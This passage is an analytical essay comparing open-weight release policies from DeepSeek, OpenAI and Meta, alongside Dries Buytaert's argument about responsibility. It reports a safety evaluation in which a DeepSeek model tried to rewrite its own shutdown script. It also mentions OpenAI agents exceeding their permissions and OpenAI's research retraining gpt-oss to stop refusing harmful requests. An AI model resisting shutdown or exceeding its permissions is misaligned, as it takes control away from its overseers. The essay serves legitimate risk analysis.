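| L3 | At or above the level of the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of danger the company has decided not to accept, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. DeepSeek doesn't use a model's overall ranking because, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, a model with an unremarkable average can still be among the most dangerous in one area.

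A hosted service and published weights need separate approvals, because the filters on DeepSeek's computers, for example, don't come with a download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company must therefore test without those filters any model it plans to publish. In November the safety organisation Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model at the company's request. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the filters, which is how a private copy would run, and 12% of the time with them.

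DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given form of release make the risk acceptable. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to.

This distinction is useful for preventing accidents. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it unchanged depends on the model's propensities. But if the weights are published, a criminal can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so developers can infer little about the danger of a deliberate attack from a low propensity for harm.

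The policy gives DeepSeek's reasons for staying with open weights. Most are familiar, such as faster research, outside inspection and keeping data on local computers. The policy also says that defenders can adapt open models to their own needs, so they don't depend entirely on closed systems that might fail. It aims to keep these benefits while managing the risks, and 赵 notes that it does not treat openness itself as the risk.

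People who blame the use rather than the tool could accept that much, but not the tiers, which restrict a model before anyone has misused it. The policy does include rules for users, since DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use cover all four risks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the permissive MIT licence DeepSeek mostly uses.

### When the comparison moves

A model's tier can change even if its weights don't, because the tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in March that equals the leading hosted models at hacking, which puts it in L3. If the hosted models have improved by September, the same weights belong in L2. If a rival then publishes a stronger model, they belong in L1. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking, so L3 may only delay a release by about that long, while the red line can block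 one permanently.

Delaying a model's release makes sense when the risk is hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair software. A delay helps less with biological risks, since a few months are rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

L1 has a different weakness. If another company has already published a model far beyond the red line, a slightly weaker one falls into L1, where the policy does not require a red-line analysis. The usual safety assessment might still catch it. The technology reporter 程 (2026) adds in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. This addresses the problem of small increases adding up if the company sometimes withholds a model because of the cumulative figure.

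In L2, DeepSeek is stricter than a simple comparison of marginal risk would require. A model that matches the strongest open-weight model needs the committee's approval, even though it seems to add no risk. This caution is justified because two models with the same test score may differ in how much they cost to run or how easily someone can retrain them.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

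OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Other developers had often judged the danger of such a model by how frequently it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the model as released, while a determined attacker will modify it. They therefore tried to modify gpt-oss as an attacker would.

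The OpenAI researchers first retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model lost none of its ability. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking, using specialist training data and tools such as a web browser. They imagined an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

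OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether attackers could raise the model's capabilities to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

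On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one test and lost to it on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two were about equal. The retrained model was far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best open-weight model at biology, but on most tests an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High, and the company released gpt-oss.

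Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. As a result, gpt-oss probably added less risk than their comparison suggested. On the other hand, attackers can keep improving a published model for years, using methods that nobody had in 2025.

OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, but the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Studies that removed hazardous material from the training data had better results, so halving the data may not be enough.

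OpenAI's method and the argument that technology is neutral both start from the premise that the user decides what a model is for. If so, a developer cannot judge an open-weight model by its intended purpose and has to find out how capable it becomes when someone adapts it for the most harmful uses.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

OpenAI's High level is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company imposes extra conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in most of the 12 company policies it compares. Anthropic, for example, uses them to decide when to strengthen its security and the safeguards on a model's release.

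A capability threshold shifts less than DeepSeek's tiers, because a model that enables novices to make a dangerous pathogen crosses it even if hosted rivals give better help. But OpenAI's definition can still shift, because it counts only the help that novices would not otherwise have had. Once several models offer the same help, a company could argue that its own model adds nothing.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply whether the company publishes a model, offers it through a programming interface or keeps it closed. The company tests models before and after adding safeguards, and releases only those that meet the standards.

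Meta's earlier framework defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, or widespread economic damage from scams. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, said the thresholds for cyberattacks seemed very high. Outcomes are also difficult to test for, because a company can measure whether a model writes convincing scams, but someone must still judge whether those scams would cause widespread damage.

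Even when developers apply one standard to every form of release, a model may meet it in some forms and not in others. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level "for release in Meta AI", the company's hosted assistant. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's computers, so the conclusion could not justify publishing the model's weights. DeepSeek makes this distinction explicit by approving different forms of release separately.

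### Between publishing and hosting

DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta mostly choose between publishing a model's weights and offering it as a hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes more options. It would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can experiment on a model without holding its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

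Approved downloads are the least convincing part of the plan. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. One careless or dishonest researcher can turn a restricted release into an open one. A sandbox avoids this, but it limits the experiments researchers can run and gives the developer some power over its critics.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced. This reverses the usual presumption in favour of publishing. The standard is demanding because nobody can test for every misuse, and applying it strictly could keep harmless models closed. They limit this problem with tiers that require more evidence only as models become more capable.

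Publishing a model does not determine how many people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. Accessibility depends on the equipment and money a model requires, how easy it is to operate, and how well it suits what people want to do.

Ease of use can matter as much as money. Solaiman and colleagues mention apps that put a simple interface on an image generator. People have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent, and some of the users and victims were minors. Few teenagers would have set up the underlying model by themselves.

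A developer therefore has to make decisions that DeepSeek's tiers don't cover, such as whether to publish a version that runs on a laptop and whether to supply software that makes retraining easy. In Morrow's model of temptation, each of these decisions changes how much money and effort misuse takes. But the developer controls this only at first, because other people can compress a published model and build an interface for it. High expense also excludes poor universities more reliably than rich criminals. Developers have good reason to hesitate before publishing a small, convenient version of a dangerous model, but the greater expense and difficulty of using the large version don't justify publishing it.

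### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, and strongly supports open weights. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website dri.es, he argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. A model's developer controls its training, testing and release. The site that distributes it controls what checks it runs on the files. A company that builds a product on the model controls what data the product can access and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model.

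He gives his own project, Drupal, as an example. Somebody who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and Drupal isn't responsible merely because its code was involved. But Drupal controls what happens when someone reports a security flaw, so it is responsible for preparing a fix and warning website owners.

Buytaert keeps more of the neutrality argument than DeepSeek or OpenAI does. He agrees that users are to blame for what they deliberately do with a model, and rejects only the claim that no one else is. He also wants governments to regulate each party separately, as they do with road safety. Governments set standards for cars and license drivers, and in many American states a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

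His principle, like Mensch's division of labour at Mistral, works less well when the same person builds and uses a product at home. It also depends on models staying within their permissions, which OpenAI's agents did not do in July.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only in exceptional cases, where safeguards in products and rules for users could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

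1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or website?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

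The comparison with closed models should count only the help an attacker can get despite the models' safeguards, which may be much less than the models could give without them.

Developers should not adopt this test unchanged. A government should need strong evidence to block a release, because doing so overrides someone else's decision and perhaps their freedom of speech. A developer can reasonably hold back its own model on much weaker evidence, because it is only using its own freedom and can still publish later.

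### Weak tests, interested judges and careless rivals

All of these rules depend on tests, which can be wrong in either direction. High scores on virology tests overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory, and a short hacking test can understate what a model can do with more time.

Wallace and colleagues say that a bad result on their hacking tests strongly suggests that a model lacks important skills, but that a good result does not prove it has reached High. Such tests are therefore better for clearing weak models than for ranking strong ones, but DeepSeek's upper tiers require ranking strong models. GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored too close together on Anthropic's test to be ranked. A company in that position could call its model either equal to the frontier or just below it.

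ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This lets the company put a doubtful case in the stricter tier, which is usually the right choice because publication can't be undone, but it also lets a company in a hurry choose the less strict one.

That would matter less if the judges were independent. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, from management and teams such as safety, law, policy and product. The committee may invite outside experts, and the company says it keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them. But the members work for a company that benefits from publishing its models, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 刘 doubts that AI companies will always keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

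OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss is open to the same criticism. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) objects that OpenAI used its own framework without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with those already available sets a standard that shifts as new models are released. Outside testing helps, as when SecureBio tested gpt-oss and Concordia tested DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek also plans to state the evaluated risks and its reasons for publishing in a document accompanying each model. For an L3 model, it should add enough of the safety-margin analysis for outsiders to challenge it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

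Even an honest and careful company cannot control its competitors. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had withheld its model, the public would soon have had similar models.

This objection is strongest against a company that expects its restraint to last forever. A delay of a few months can be valuable when the risk is hacking, and only a handful of companies can train a leading open-weight model, so each one that holds back makes an early release less likely. But if tiers are based on comparison with other models, one company's carelessness can spread. Once it publishes a strong hacking model, every company with a rule like DeepSeek's may treat its own as less of a concern. A fixed limit doesn't have this effect, so it makes sense to apply DeepSeek's red lines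 to L1 models as well, at least in biology.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that is average at writing, as good as the best open-weight model at biology, and as good as the leading hosted models at hacking. The scores below are invented and out of 100.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive writing | 45 | 60 | 70 |
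| Biology | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Hacking | 80 | 55 | 80 |

Under DeepSeek's policy, writing ability matters mainly for the risk of manipulation, where the model is in L1. The model is in L2 for biology and L3 for hacking. The company can't publish the weights used for writing while withholding those used for hacking, so the decision depends on the strictest tier. Assuming the model is in L1 for loss of control, that tier is L3, and the weights stay private unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin in hacking.

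The company could still offer the model as a hosted service if it passes that separate assessment. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists other options for a model with unacceptable risk, including pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous ability. Removing hacking skill would be difficult here because it is hard to separate from programming skill.

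Buytaert's test gives a different result. Persuasive writing could help fraudsters, but fraud isn't catastrophic in his sense. In biology, the model offers nothing people can't already download, so it doesn't make a catastrophe much easier. Hacking is harder to judge because an attacker without access to an unrestricted hosted model would go from a score of 55 to 80, and nobody knows whether that makes a catastrophe much easier or merely causes more ordinary break-ins. Whether blocking the release would help depends on how soon a rival will publish something similar. Without clear evidence on both points, the government should not intervene.

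| Area | DeepSeek's policy | Buytaert's test for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive writing | Publish after the usual assessment | Do not block |
| Biology | Publish only after a red-line analysis and the committee's approval | Do not block |
| Hacking | Withhold unless there is a documented safety margin | Do not block without clear evidence of catastrophic risk and of a benefit from blocking |

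Both rules compare the model with what people already have, and neither treats the model's writing as a reason to stop the release. They differ over hacking because DeepSeek has to show that an L3 model is safe enough to publish, while Buytaert's government has to show that it is too dangerous. When the evidence is poor, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

Now suppose that six months later another company has published a model that scores 85 in hacking. The new model drops to L1 in hacking, and blocking it would achieve very little. Both rules now allow publication, as long as DeepSeek's committee is satisfied about biology.

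The rules disagree more if tests show that a score of 60 in biology is already enough to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. DeepSeek's red-line analysis should then stop the new model, even though a model with the same score is already available. Buytaert's first question compares the new model with the older one, so the answer is still no, and the government allows the release. He has a point about governments, since a ban would leave the older model in circulation. But DeepSeek's answer is better for a developer. Equal scores don't prove that the two models are equally useful to an attacker, and if the new one is even slightly easier to use, the result could be a pandemic.

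In the original case, the company can satisfy both rules by offering the hosted model to defenders now, withholding the weights, and reconsidering in a few months, when the most serious flaws have been repaired or a rival has published something similar. Buytaert's test allows this, because it limits when a government may block a release but does not require anyone to publish.
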